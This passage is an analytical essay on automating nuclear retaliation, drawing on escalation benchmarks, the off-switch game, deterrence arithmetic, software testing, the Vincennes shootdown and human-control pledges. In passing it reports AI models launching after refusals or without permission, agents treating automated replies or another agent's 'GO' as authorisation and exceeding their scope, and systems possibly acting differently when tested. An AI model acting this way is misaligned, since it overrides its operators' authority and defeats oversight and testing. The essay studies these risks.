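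Newer models have also replaced the ones in these studies. Xu and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra since GPT-5.2. Greater ability alone may not help. Among the 12 models in *Nuclear Deployed!*, those that scored higher on a standard reasoning test were more likely to go ahead after a refusal. Twelve models are too few to establish a trend, but the 2026 incidents suggest newer models still sometimes exceed their instructions.

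For these reasons, the launch rates are of little use as predictions. Comparisons within a single experiment are much more reliable, because the fiction, the pressure and any suspicion of a test were mostly the same in both conditions. A rule requiring permission made GPT-4o far more obedient, but not fully obedient. The language of the reasoning changed Claude Sonnet's decision in an otherwise identical situation. The evidence for GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is weaker, because the stories changed as well.

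### Five answers to one prompt

The most important evidence on whether a machine will follow its protocol is how consistently a model answers the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times in the same words, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed on just 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave five identical answers on 72 percent, and the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 25 percent. On 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 percent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all.

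Five identical answers are a demanding standard. A model that gave its preferred answer 84 percent of the time on every prompt would agree with itself five times out of five on only about 42 percent of them (0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42). Similarly, if a model has a chance *p* of choosing a nuclear option on some prompt, the chance that five runs include both nuclear and non-nuclear answers is

1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵.

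When *p* is only 5 percent, this is about 23 percent, so a model that nearly always holds back can still produce a mixed result.

By the same arithmetic, rare launches are hard to find. If *p* is 5 percent, five runs would all come out non-nuclear 77 percent of the time. A tester would need 59 runs of the same scenario to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one nuclear answer. If *p* is 1 percent, close to GPT-4o's rate without authority, the tester would need about 300.

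Part of the inconsistency comes from random sampling, which operators can control. Jensen and colleagues ran the models with the usual sampling, but a designer could switch it off or take a majority vote of several runs. Voting helps less the closer the chance of a nuclear answer is to 50 percent. If each run has a 5 percent chance of a nuclear answer, a majority of five runs will be nuclear only about 0.1 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent, the majority will still be nuclear about 32 percent of the time.

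Turning off random sampling would make the model give the same answer every time, but only to identical text. Two reports of the same attack would differ in their times, wording and order, and perhaps in their language. Claude Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent when the prompt included one unrelated sentence that a rule-based system would have ignored.

The benchmark gave the models no protocol to follow. Its questions had no correct answers, human experts would disagree on them as well, and there are no human results for comparison. A model with a clear rule and a clear case would probably be much more consistent, as GPT-4o mostly was when it needed permission. But ordinary software can apply a clear rule, so operators would have little reason to use a language model if every case were clear. They would want it for the cases that the rule doesn't settle, and the benchmark suggests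 that in those cases the model's answer could vary by chance from one run to the next.

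## Would a system that understood the intention do better, and could anyone check?

The models in the benchmark had no particular leader's wishes to go by, which may partly explain why their answers varied. A defender of automation could reply that a much more capable AI would infer those wishes. It could study a president's speeches, notes and peacetime choices, and conclude that an order about "explosions" was never meant to cover an accident at one of the country's own depots. It would then follow the order's purpose when the literal wording conflicted with it.

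Given a description of the accident, the terrorist bomb or the unheard ceasefire, a current language model would probably answer that whoever gave the order didn't want a launch. But recognising such a situation from damaged sensors is much harder than answering a question about a description of it. Knowing what someone wants also doesn't guarantee acting on it. In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes noted that a reply to its request was probably automated but still treated it as permission.

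### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. In their model, the machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to the person and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

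Suppose the action is a nuclear launch. Holding fire has a value of 0, a launch the operator wants 1, and an unwanted launch −10. If the machine estimates a 95 percent chance that the operator wants a launch, launching without asking has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If it asks first, a sensible operator approves the launch only if he wants it, so the expected value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

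| Machine's estimate that the operator wants a launch | Launch without asking | Hold fire | Ask first | Gain from asking, over the next best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the person always chooses what is best for them, asking is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The machine gains because the person's answer is evidence about what the person wants. As the machine becomes more certain, it learns less from the answer, and once it is fully certain it has no reason to ask.

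The result is weaker when the operator can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. In the nuclear example, suppose the operator gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. A machine that is 95 percent sure still does better by asking (0.805 against 0.45). A machine that is 99 percent sure does slightly better by launching without asking (0.89 against 0.881).

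A wrongly confident machine could therefore bypass its operator while trying to serve him. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when people have limited rationality, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, so designers should avoid learning methods that ignore uncertainty. Many trained classifiers have a version of this fault, since they can assign 95 percent probability to one scenario when the evidence fits none of the available ones.

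*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's choice for any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. But all of this work assumes that the machine's goal is to do what is best for the person. Engineers can't write that goal directly into a language model, and the 2026 incidents are a reason to doubt that training reliably produces it.

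### When nobody can answer

The game has a more serious problem as a model for a Dead Hand. Authority passes to the machine when the operator is dead or out of reach, so the operator can't answer the machine's question.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person whose reply is unrelated to what they want, such as someone who presses the switch at random. The machine then gains nothing by waiting for the reply, so it might as well decide for itself whether to act or switch off. The paper does not discuss a dead operator, but the case is much the same. In the example, a machine that is 95 percent sure the operator wants a launch would launch on its own estimate. The operator would not have wanted one in 20 of those launches, and asking would have prevented them.

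Designers could decide in advance what silence from the leadership means. If it counts as a refusal, an enemy can prevent retaliation by killing the leaders. If it counts as consent, or even as evidence of an attack, the machine has the same weakness as Perimeter's rule, because leaders can be silent while still alive.

Waiting would help if the missiles could survive long enough. A machine that was still unsure after an hour could look for a surviving minister, general or submarine captain. But anyone with the authority and knowledge to answer its question could give the launch order themselves, so the machine would only need to find them and connect the call.

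Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a machine may know exactly what a person wants and still choose disastrously because it lacks some fact that the person has. In the ceasefire case, the leaders know that the war is over and the machine doesn't. An attack that prevents the machine from consulting its operators is also likely to cut off much of the information it would need to decide without them.

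### Discretion and deterrence

A system that can withhold a strike can serve its operators better after an accident or a false alarm, but it is also less certain to retaliate after a real attack, which weakens the kind of commitment Schelling described. This problem grows as the system gets better at understanding people. If Kavka is right that a decent leader would have no good reason to retaliate once deterrence had failed, an enemy might expect a machine that understood the leader not to retaliate.

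An enemy could also try to influence the decision. Shanahan warned in 2025 that adversaries could fabricate audio or video of political and military leaders, or use language models to tailor disinformation that distorts warning indicators and even internal military messages. He was mainly concerned about human decision-makers, but a machine that weighs messages could be deceived in the same way. After destroying the capital, an attacker could send it a convincing fake video of the president saying the explosion was an accident. Such manipulation doesn't always need to be sophisticated. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent took the word "GO" from another agent as authorisation.

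The designers could make the machine ignore any message without a valid code. This would block the false video, but also true news of a ceasefire from an ordinary radio broadcast. An enemy could also argue honestly that retaliation would kill millions of people and bring nobody back. Unlike a fixed rule, a system that understands why people want what they want might be persuaded by this argument, and its operators might even agree.

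One reply is that deterrence doesn't need certain retaliation. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the attack goes unanswered and loses *L* if the victim retaliates, and let *r* be the chance of retaliation. The attack has a negative expected value for the attacker when

*r* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

If an attacker would lose 20 times as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking, a chance of retaliation just under 5 percent is enough to deter it. This favours giving the system discretion, since few people would expect a sensible system to miss 19 real attacks out of 20. The chance needs to be higher in a severe crisis, when an enemy may believe that war is coming anyway and that striking first would spare it much of the damage. If that raises the gain to half of the loss, the chance of retaliation has to be above a third. The calculation assumes that the enemy weighs the odds calmly.

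Nuclear threats already leave room for discretion. A president can decline to retaliate, and a British prime minister may have told a submarine captain to use his own judgment. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automating a threat strengthens it only modestly, and discretion probably weakens a threat even less when a country is threatening to answer a nuclear attack on itself.

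Whether discretion is worth having depends on how many mistaken launches it prevents and how much more likely it makes an attack. Take the values from the earlier deterrence example, where peace is worth 1, an unanswered attack 0.2 and an answered attack 0, and let a mistaken launch also be worth 0. Suppose a rigid system keeps the chance of an attack at 5 percent and, if no attack comes, has a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake. Its expected value is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405.

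Now suppose a system with discretion has only a 0.1 percent chance of launching by mistake, but answers just half of real attacks. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a country with this system, the expected value is

(1 − *a*) × 0.999 + *a* × 0.5 × 0.2.

This is better than 0.9405 as long as *a* is below about 6.5 percent. The country would gain if discretion raised the chance of an attack from 5 to 6 percent, but lose if the chance rose to 7 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones precisely enough to distinguish 6 percent from 7.

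A compromise would be to let the system decide whether an attack had happened and who was responsible, but require it to retaliate if the answer was clear. An enemy would have little hope of persuading the system not to retaliate, but could still try to make its attack look like an accident or somebody else's work. The leader would also be committed to a retaliation that he might no longer want.

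### Three million tests

Suppose engineers built a system that seemed to strike the right balance. They would still have to show that it worked.

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of the situations it will face, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate for which that chance is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

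*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. To bring this upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, testers need about three million tests without a failure. If the system fails once, they need about 4.7 million in total. If engineers then retrain it to remove the fault, they have a different system, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

Even with a failure rate of one in a million assessments, a system that assesses new sensor data every minute would fail about once every two years.

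A computer that ran one simulated attack per second would finish three million tests in five weeks. But the 3/*n* bound holds only if the tests are independent and drawn from the same range of situations that the system will meet in use. Testers who ran three million variations on one kind of missile attack would learn very little about how the system would respond to an attack that began by disabling the satellites.

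Nobody knows in what situations nuclear attacks could occur, because no country has fired nuclear missiles at another. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that no current model or simulation could capture the complexity of the whole American nuclear command system during a real crisis. He considered exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. A trained system might also behave differently if it detected signs that it was being tested.

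To grade the system, testers need to know the right answer. They can check whether it recognised a simulated missile because they put the missile there. To check whether it understood the president's intention, they would have to ask the president, and he can only judge the scenarios they think to show him. The system is supposed to do better than a fixed rule in cases nobody thought of, so those cases matter most, but they are also the hardest to test.

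Ordinary days do provide realistic tests of whether the system holds fire in peacetime, but they accumulate slowly. Thirty years without a mistaken launch would still be compatible with a chance of almost 10 percent a year. The true chance could be far lower, and engineers may have other reasons to think so, such as having read the code, but the record alone couldn't show it.

### Parnas and the software for missile defence

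Computer scientists argued over nearly the same problem in the 1980s. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to develop a defence against missiles. David Parnas, a software engineering researcher who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising the SDI on computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he did not object to military research in general and that his conclusions weren't political.

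He began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In a bridge or an analogue circuit, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test a few points and infer the behaviour between them. Software can behave completely differently after a tiny change, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Computer hardware also has many states, but it consists of many copies of small parts that engineers can test exhaustively.

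Missile defence had further problems. The programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. The attack would knock out sensors and communication links, and nobody could predict which ones. No one could test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to fix the software. Parnas noted that military software usually becomes reliable through corrections in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

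He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." This claim is about trust and leaves open the possibility that the software would work. The same summer, he told The New York Times (1985) that the worst problem was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". By December he was making the case to a congressional committee, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

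His opponents thought he had mistaken a difficult problem for an impossible one. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft statement from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that no law of computer science prevents people from making a large program reliable without testing it in war. Engineers could test the program in simulations more demanding than the real environment, prove mathematically that parts of it were correct, and have a computer check the proofs. Many programs already contained sections for emergencies that were too dangerous or expensive to stage.

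The draft's best example is the software AT&T used when American telephone exchanges became electronic. According to the draft, the program was about as long as the one proposed for SDI, was structurally more complex, and worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. This counts against a strong version of Parnas's claim. But telephone engineers knew what a call looked like, no enemy was trying to make the exchanges fail, and the engineers could fix a fault the next day.

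Mathematical proof is better suited to checking a rule-based system than a trained one. A proof can show that code satisfies its specification, which would have helped with a fault like Knight Capital's but not with the loss of the Tornado. For a system meant to understand intentions, nobody has a specification precise enough for a proof.

The draft also says that "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." This is persuasive for a missile shield, since an attacker who expects to lose most of his missiles may not attack. It also works for a retaliation system that occasionally misses a real attack, because deterrence may need only a substantial chance of retaliation. But it doesn't apply to a system that launches when there has been no attack.

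A simple Dead Hand avoids Parnas's objection about complexity, because a rule with three conditions needs far less software than a missile shield. His objections about the lack of realistic tests, enemy interference and the lack of time for repairs would still apply. Replacing the rule with a model that understands the president would bring back the complexity.

### What a fail-safe review would look at

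Without proof, governments can at least look systematically for weaknesses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes periodic, comprehensive reviews of a country's nuclear weapon systems to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. Typical safeguards include coded locks on weapons, physical switches that prevent a detonation, and a rule that no single person can launch. Congress required a new American review in 2022, and the reviewers finished it in 2024. Such reviews are more practical than a treaty because a state can do them without negotiating with anyone.

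The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, called in September 2026 for new fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) lists assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that people can adequately test the technology. Reviewers would have to look beyond the launch system to intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice to leaders, where AI is already coming into use.

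Shanahan (2026) took a similarly wide view the same month in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*. He said that the most consequential risks might come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, rather than from giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons. He added that for some failures "there may not be a second chance", which was also Parnas's worry about debugging during a war.

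Other proposals specify what reviewers might look for. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, wants "firebreaks" that block any action leading to nuclear use unless a person approves it. He says AI that assists with early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI should not select nuclear targets. He also wants nuclear states to report regularly on their AI tools to a standing group of government experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also proposes independent audits.

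These proposals would rule out a Dead Hand run by AI rather than certify one, which makes them easier to check. An inspector with access can find out whether a cable connects a warning computer to the launch system, but no comparable inspection would reveal whether a trained model would hold fire after an accident and retaliate after an attack. Other countries would have even less evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* points out that they may be unable to verify even that people control a rival's weapons.

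## Would a person in the same post follow the intention better?

The alternative to a machine with authority over retaliation is an officer or a president with the same authority, the same data and the same few minutes to decide. A machine's faults are a reason not to automate the decision only if a person in that post would do better.

### The case for doubt

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argued in a 2026 article in the journal *Survival* that human flaws such as doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, according to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet. Following Schelling and other Cold War strategists, he holds that deterrence depends on time, communication and the chance to reassess. A person can ask whether a warning makes sense, call someone to find out what an order is for, and refuse to carry it out. One of his examples is Petrov,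 who departed from his instructions in 1983.

History supports this argument less than it seems to. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed each one without looking at it would also have been right every time. Nobody knows how often people would doubt a real attack, or refuse a valid order to retaliate. Still, a tendency to disbelieve alarms is useful when nearly all of them will be false.

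Orlando also argues that AI copes badly with new situations, but his evidence is dated. He relies on CAPTCHA puzzles and on GPT-4's failure to explain its own reasoning.

People can only act on their doubts if their training leaves room for it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, Chris McGuire says that Americans can be confident their crews will carry out a president's order because the crews train extensively for it. He thinks Russia automated its system, Perimeter, partly because its leaders "don't trust their people to use the weapon". He cites no evidence for that, and other accounts give different reasons. But if he is right about American crews, their willingness to refuse isn't much of a safeguard, because they would also carry out a mistaken order that arrived with valid codes.

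The other former official, Pranay Vaddi, says the American system tries to avoid relying on one person deciding not to turn a key. Doubt is probably more useful earlier, from the officers who assess a warning and the president who hears their assessment.

### The Okinawa story

The most dramatic story of a crew that questioned a launch order comes from Okinawa, and it is probably not reliable. John Bordne, a missile mechanic at an American site there, says his crew received an order to launch its four nuclear missiles on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

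Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* gives Bordne's account. The codes were correct, so the launch officer, Captain William Bassett, opened a pouch containing the keys and the targets. Only one of the four missiles had a Soviet target, and the crew did not see why they should attack other countries. A lieutenant in charge of another crew was going ahead with his launch, so Bassett sent two armed airmen to stop him. Bordne then pointed out that the major who had issued the order hadn't sounded upset and might have made a mistake. Bassett asked the major to confirm or withdraw the order, and within seconds the major nervously withdrew it.

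Six other airmen who served at the Okinawa sites during the crisis disputed this, and Air Force historians found no record of it. The Japanese agency Kyodo News had treated the story as confirmed by an unnamed member of Bordne's crew (*U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*). When Stars and Stripes found this man, he said he had been in the power room, had heard none of the conversation, and had not known of a launch order until Bordne told him about it half a century later.

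Bordne's account also faces technical objections. For *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025) consulted a launch officer who served on Okinawa from 1965. He said that crews there had no pouches, launch keys or knowledge of their targets. If that was already true in 1962, the crew could not have questioned the order because of its targets. Mindling, who worked on the same type of missile in Germany, thinks something unusual may have happened on Bordne's shift and that fading memory exaggerated it.

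The records may never settle whether the story is true. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has studied nuclear accidents, told Stars and Stripes that a mention in the squadron's history would strongly confirm it. The lack of a mention would not be strong evidence against it, because the military sometimes covers up embarrassing events.

Even if Bordne is right, his story only partly favours people. One officer asked what the order was for, while another was about to carry it out. The outcome depended on which of them had the higher rank, and a person had given the mistaken order.

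### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system recorded what its radar detected and what the operators' displays showed, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew believed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the Airbus climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

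The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. One operator picked up an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground, because his equipment did not automatically follow the airliner away from the airport. He announced that the airliner was an F-14, and almost everyone accepted this.

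About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was losing height, though his own display showed it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on the report without checking it against the display directly in front of him. He later testified about the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was occupied with the gunboats, and the large screens he was watching couldn't show altitude in real time.

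The general who reviewed the investigation favoured an explanation called "scenario fulfillment". Once the petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected data that didn't fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, gives a more mechanical explanation. The ship's computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, he received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. Both explanations may be partly true. Under the second, the system's design is more to blame, but the adviser could still have seen from his display that the airliner was climbing.

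Senior officers disagreed about how much this mistake mattered. The general thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship, had not answered any warnings and could have attacked from its actual height. With accurate data, a machine that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, but one that used Crowe's reasons as its rule would still have shot it down.

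Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS Sides correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He noticed that it was climbing gradually, gave off no signals typical of an F-14 and did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. Cox reports that Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed the cruiser's more powerful radar gave its crew a better picture.

The cruiser's captain, William Rogers, had also gone beyond his orders. Before the airliner took off, he pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters because his helicopter had reported coming under fire, although standing orders forbade entering those waters. Some AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, but replacing them with people would not remove that problem.

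Rogers had a reason to hurry that a leader considering nuclear retaliation may not have. If the plane had been an F-14, firing first could have saved his crew. After nuclear explosions, a launch can't save the people already killed, and a country with surviving submarines can take time to find out what happened. Launch on warning puts a leader in a position much more like Rogers's, because the leader may lose the missiles by waiting.

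### Automation bias

The crew of the Vincennes believed each other over the machine's data, which were right. Automation bias is the opposite mistake, trusting the machine too readily. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had learned to trust its system this way. Shanahan warns that the bias is especially dangerous in a crisis, when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and people are under extreme stress.

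An undergraduate thesis tested automation bias in a situation like Petrov's. Its 113 participants each worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis they had 25 warning indicators and one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from an AI, that the experimenter controlled.

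After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI gave one group reasonable advice every time and gave the other group one obviously excessive warning. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
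|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The difference is large, but it depends on only a few decisions, because the percentages represent about 3 of 34 people in the first group and 11 of 35 in the second. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and a survey can't reproduce the pressure of a nuclear crisis. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert. Some participants may simply have deferred to a confident adviser, as the officer on the Vincennes did.

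Seeing the AI fail once seems to have made people more careful. Officers' training could easily include such failures. But the AI was wrong in the fifth crisis, so the experiment can't show whether people who had seen a failure would also ignore a correct warning.

Having another machine do the checking may not help. Two older language models also went through the experiment's crises, ten times each per condition. Neither launched in the fifth crisis without AI advice. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-4 launched in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-3.5 in 9.

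Suppose a person approves 31 percent of mistaken launch recommendations, as in the experiment, and refuses 10 percent of valid ones (an invented figure). Requiring that person's approval prevents about two-thirds of mistaken launches. Requiring approval from two such people who judge independently prevents about 90 percent (1 − 0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.90), but it raises the chance of blocking a valid launch from 10 to 19 percent. If the second person just trusts the first, adding the second approval changes neither error rate.

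### How long anyone would have to check

Orlando writes that hypersonic weapons and short distances between rivals may leave as little as three minutes for a decision. Participants in the experiment had about four seconds for each indicator. In 1979, NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that its warning was false. A leader with three minutes would have had to decide before then. An American president, who might have just under ten minutes, would have had almost no time left after NORAD reached its conclusion.

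The crew of the Vincennes detected the airliner just over seven minutes before Rogers decided to fire. He learned of a possible threat about four minutes before his decision, and had less than one minute left once the aircraft came within ten miles. If he had decided earlier, he would have had even less information. More time might have helped, but only if somebody had used it to check the aircraft's altitude.

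AI could give people more time by processing warning data faster, but military organisations may use the time saved to act sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, describes one panellist's argument that slowness can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. The report also recommends testing how well people and AI perform together, since a good model can still lead its user to a bad decision.

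A person seems most likely to follow the intention behind an order when he has time to think and can check the machine against independent information. He also needs permission to say no, since otherwise his approval may be little more than a formality.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain, France and China have all said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is fairly new as official policy. McGuire recalls proposing such a commitment when he worked at the White House in 2021. Pentagon officials found it strange because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He says it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because officials there had more important things to argue about.

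The main commitments differ in what they cover, as ChinaTalk and Shanahan describe them:

| Commitment | What it says | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human stays in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Humans keep control of, and stay involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | UN working paper, which does not mention AI |
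| United States and China, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching statements after a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, not binding |
| US defence authorisation legislation | People must take positive action to carry out decisions on nuclear use, and AI must not add risks to strategic forces | Act of Congress, which also encourages AI in supporting roles |

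Attempts to spread the commitment more widely have had mixed results. Shanahan notes that a draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI included human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by a large majority, but the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it.

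In 2026, a Pentagon spokesperson repeated that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. That March, the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI was "now integral" to how his command analyses large amounts of data, as Kimball reports. These statements are compatible because keeping a human in the loop doesn't prevent AI from shaping what that human knows.

### What the promises leave open

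None of these commitments specifies how much the human must understand or how much time they must have to decide. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds is still in the loop, and humans were in the loop throughout the Vincennes incident.

It is also unclear which actions are "critical to informing" a decision. Software that combines reports from several sensors might count, and so might an AI that summarises intelligence about an enemy's plans. The US–China statement avoids this problem by covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this leaves out most of the ways AI is likely to influence that decision.

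McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects people to delegate many later decisions, possibly including some to AI, once nuclear weapons are flying in either direction. If governments interpret their promises the same way, those promises may not cover a Dead Hand, which acts only after an enemy has used nuclear weapons. The American policy is worded more strictly, because it applies "in all cases".

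A government could even claim that a Dead Hand complies with a pledge to keep humans in the loop. In Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a human president chooses every response in advance and switches the system on. Perimeter's duty officers would also count as humans in the loop, even if they had to launch whenever the conditions held. Vaddi describes a milder version that might become possible, in which a president approves a general option and autonomous weapons then choose when and where to strike. To exclude these arrangements, a pledge would have to require a person to decide after seeing evidence of the particular attack.

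The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that any AI tool introduced for a supporting task require new testing and authorisation before being used for a more sensitive one. Congress could also require reports on the most sensitive uses. These measures would help a government keep its own promise but would do less to convince a rival.

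Vaddi points out that verifying the pledges would require knowing how each country is building AI into its military, which is a closely guarded secret. Inspectors could watch an exercise in which a president makes every decision, but they still wouldn't know whether the same system had an automatic mode for wartime. Operators could also change the software after the inspectors left.

Secrecy may also help deter attacks. Orlando doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance with a ban on AI launch decisions, but he thinks this uncertainty is useful, because an attacker who suspects an automatic response is less likely to attack. He compares it to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains by seeming capable of anything. He still concludes that giving AI the decision would bring no security benefit and would create a catastrophic risk. These views are consistent, since a state can benefit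 from the suspicion without doing so. But a government that agreed with him would have a reason to refuse inspections even if it were complying with the ban.
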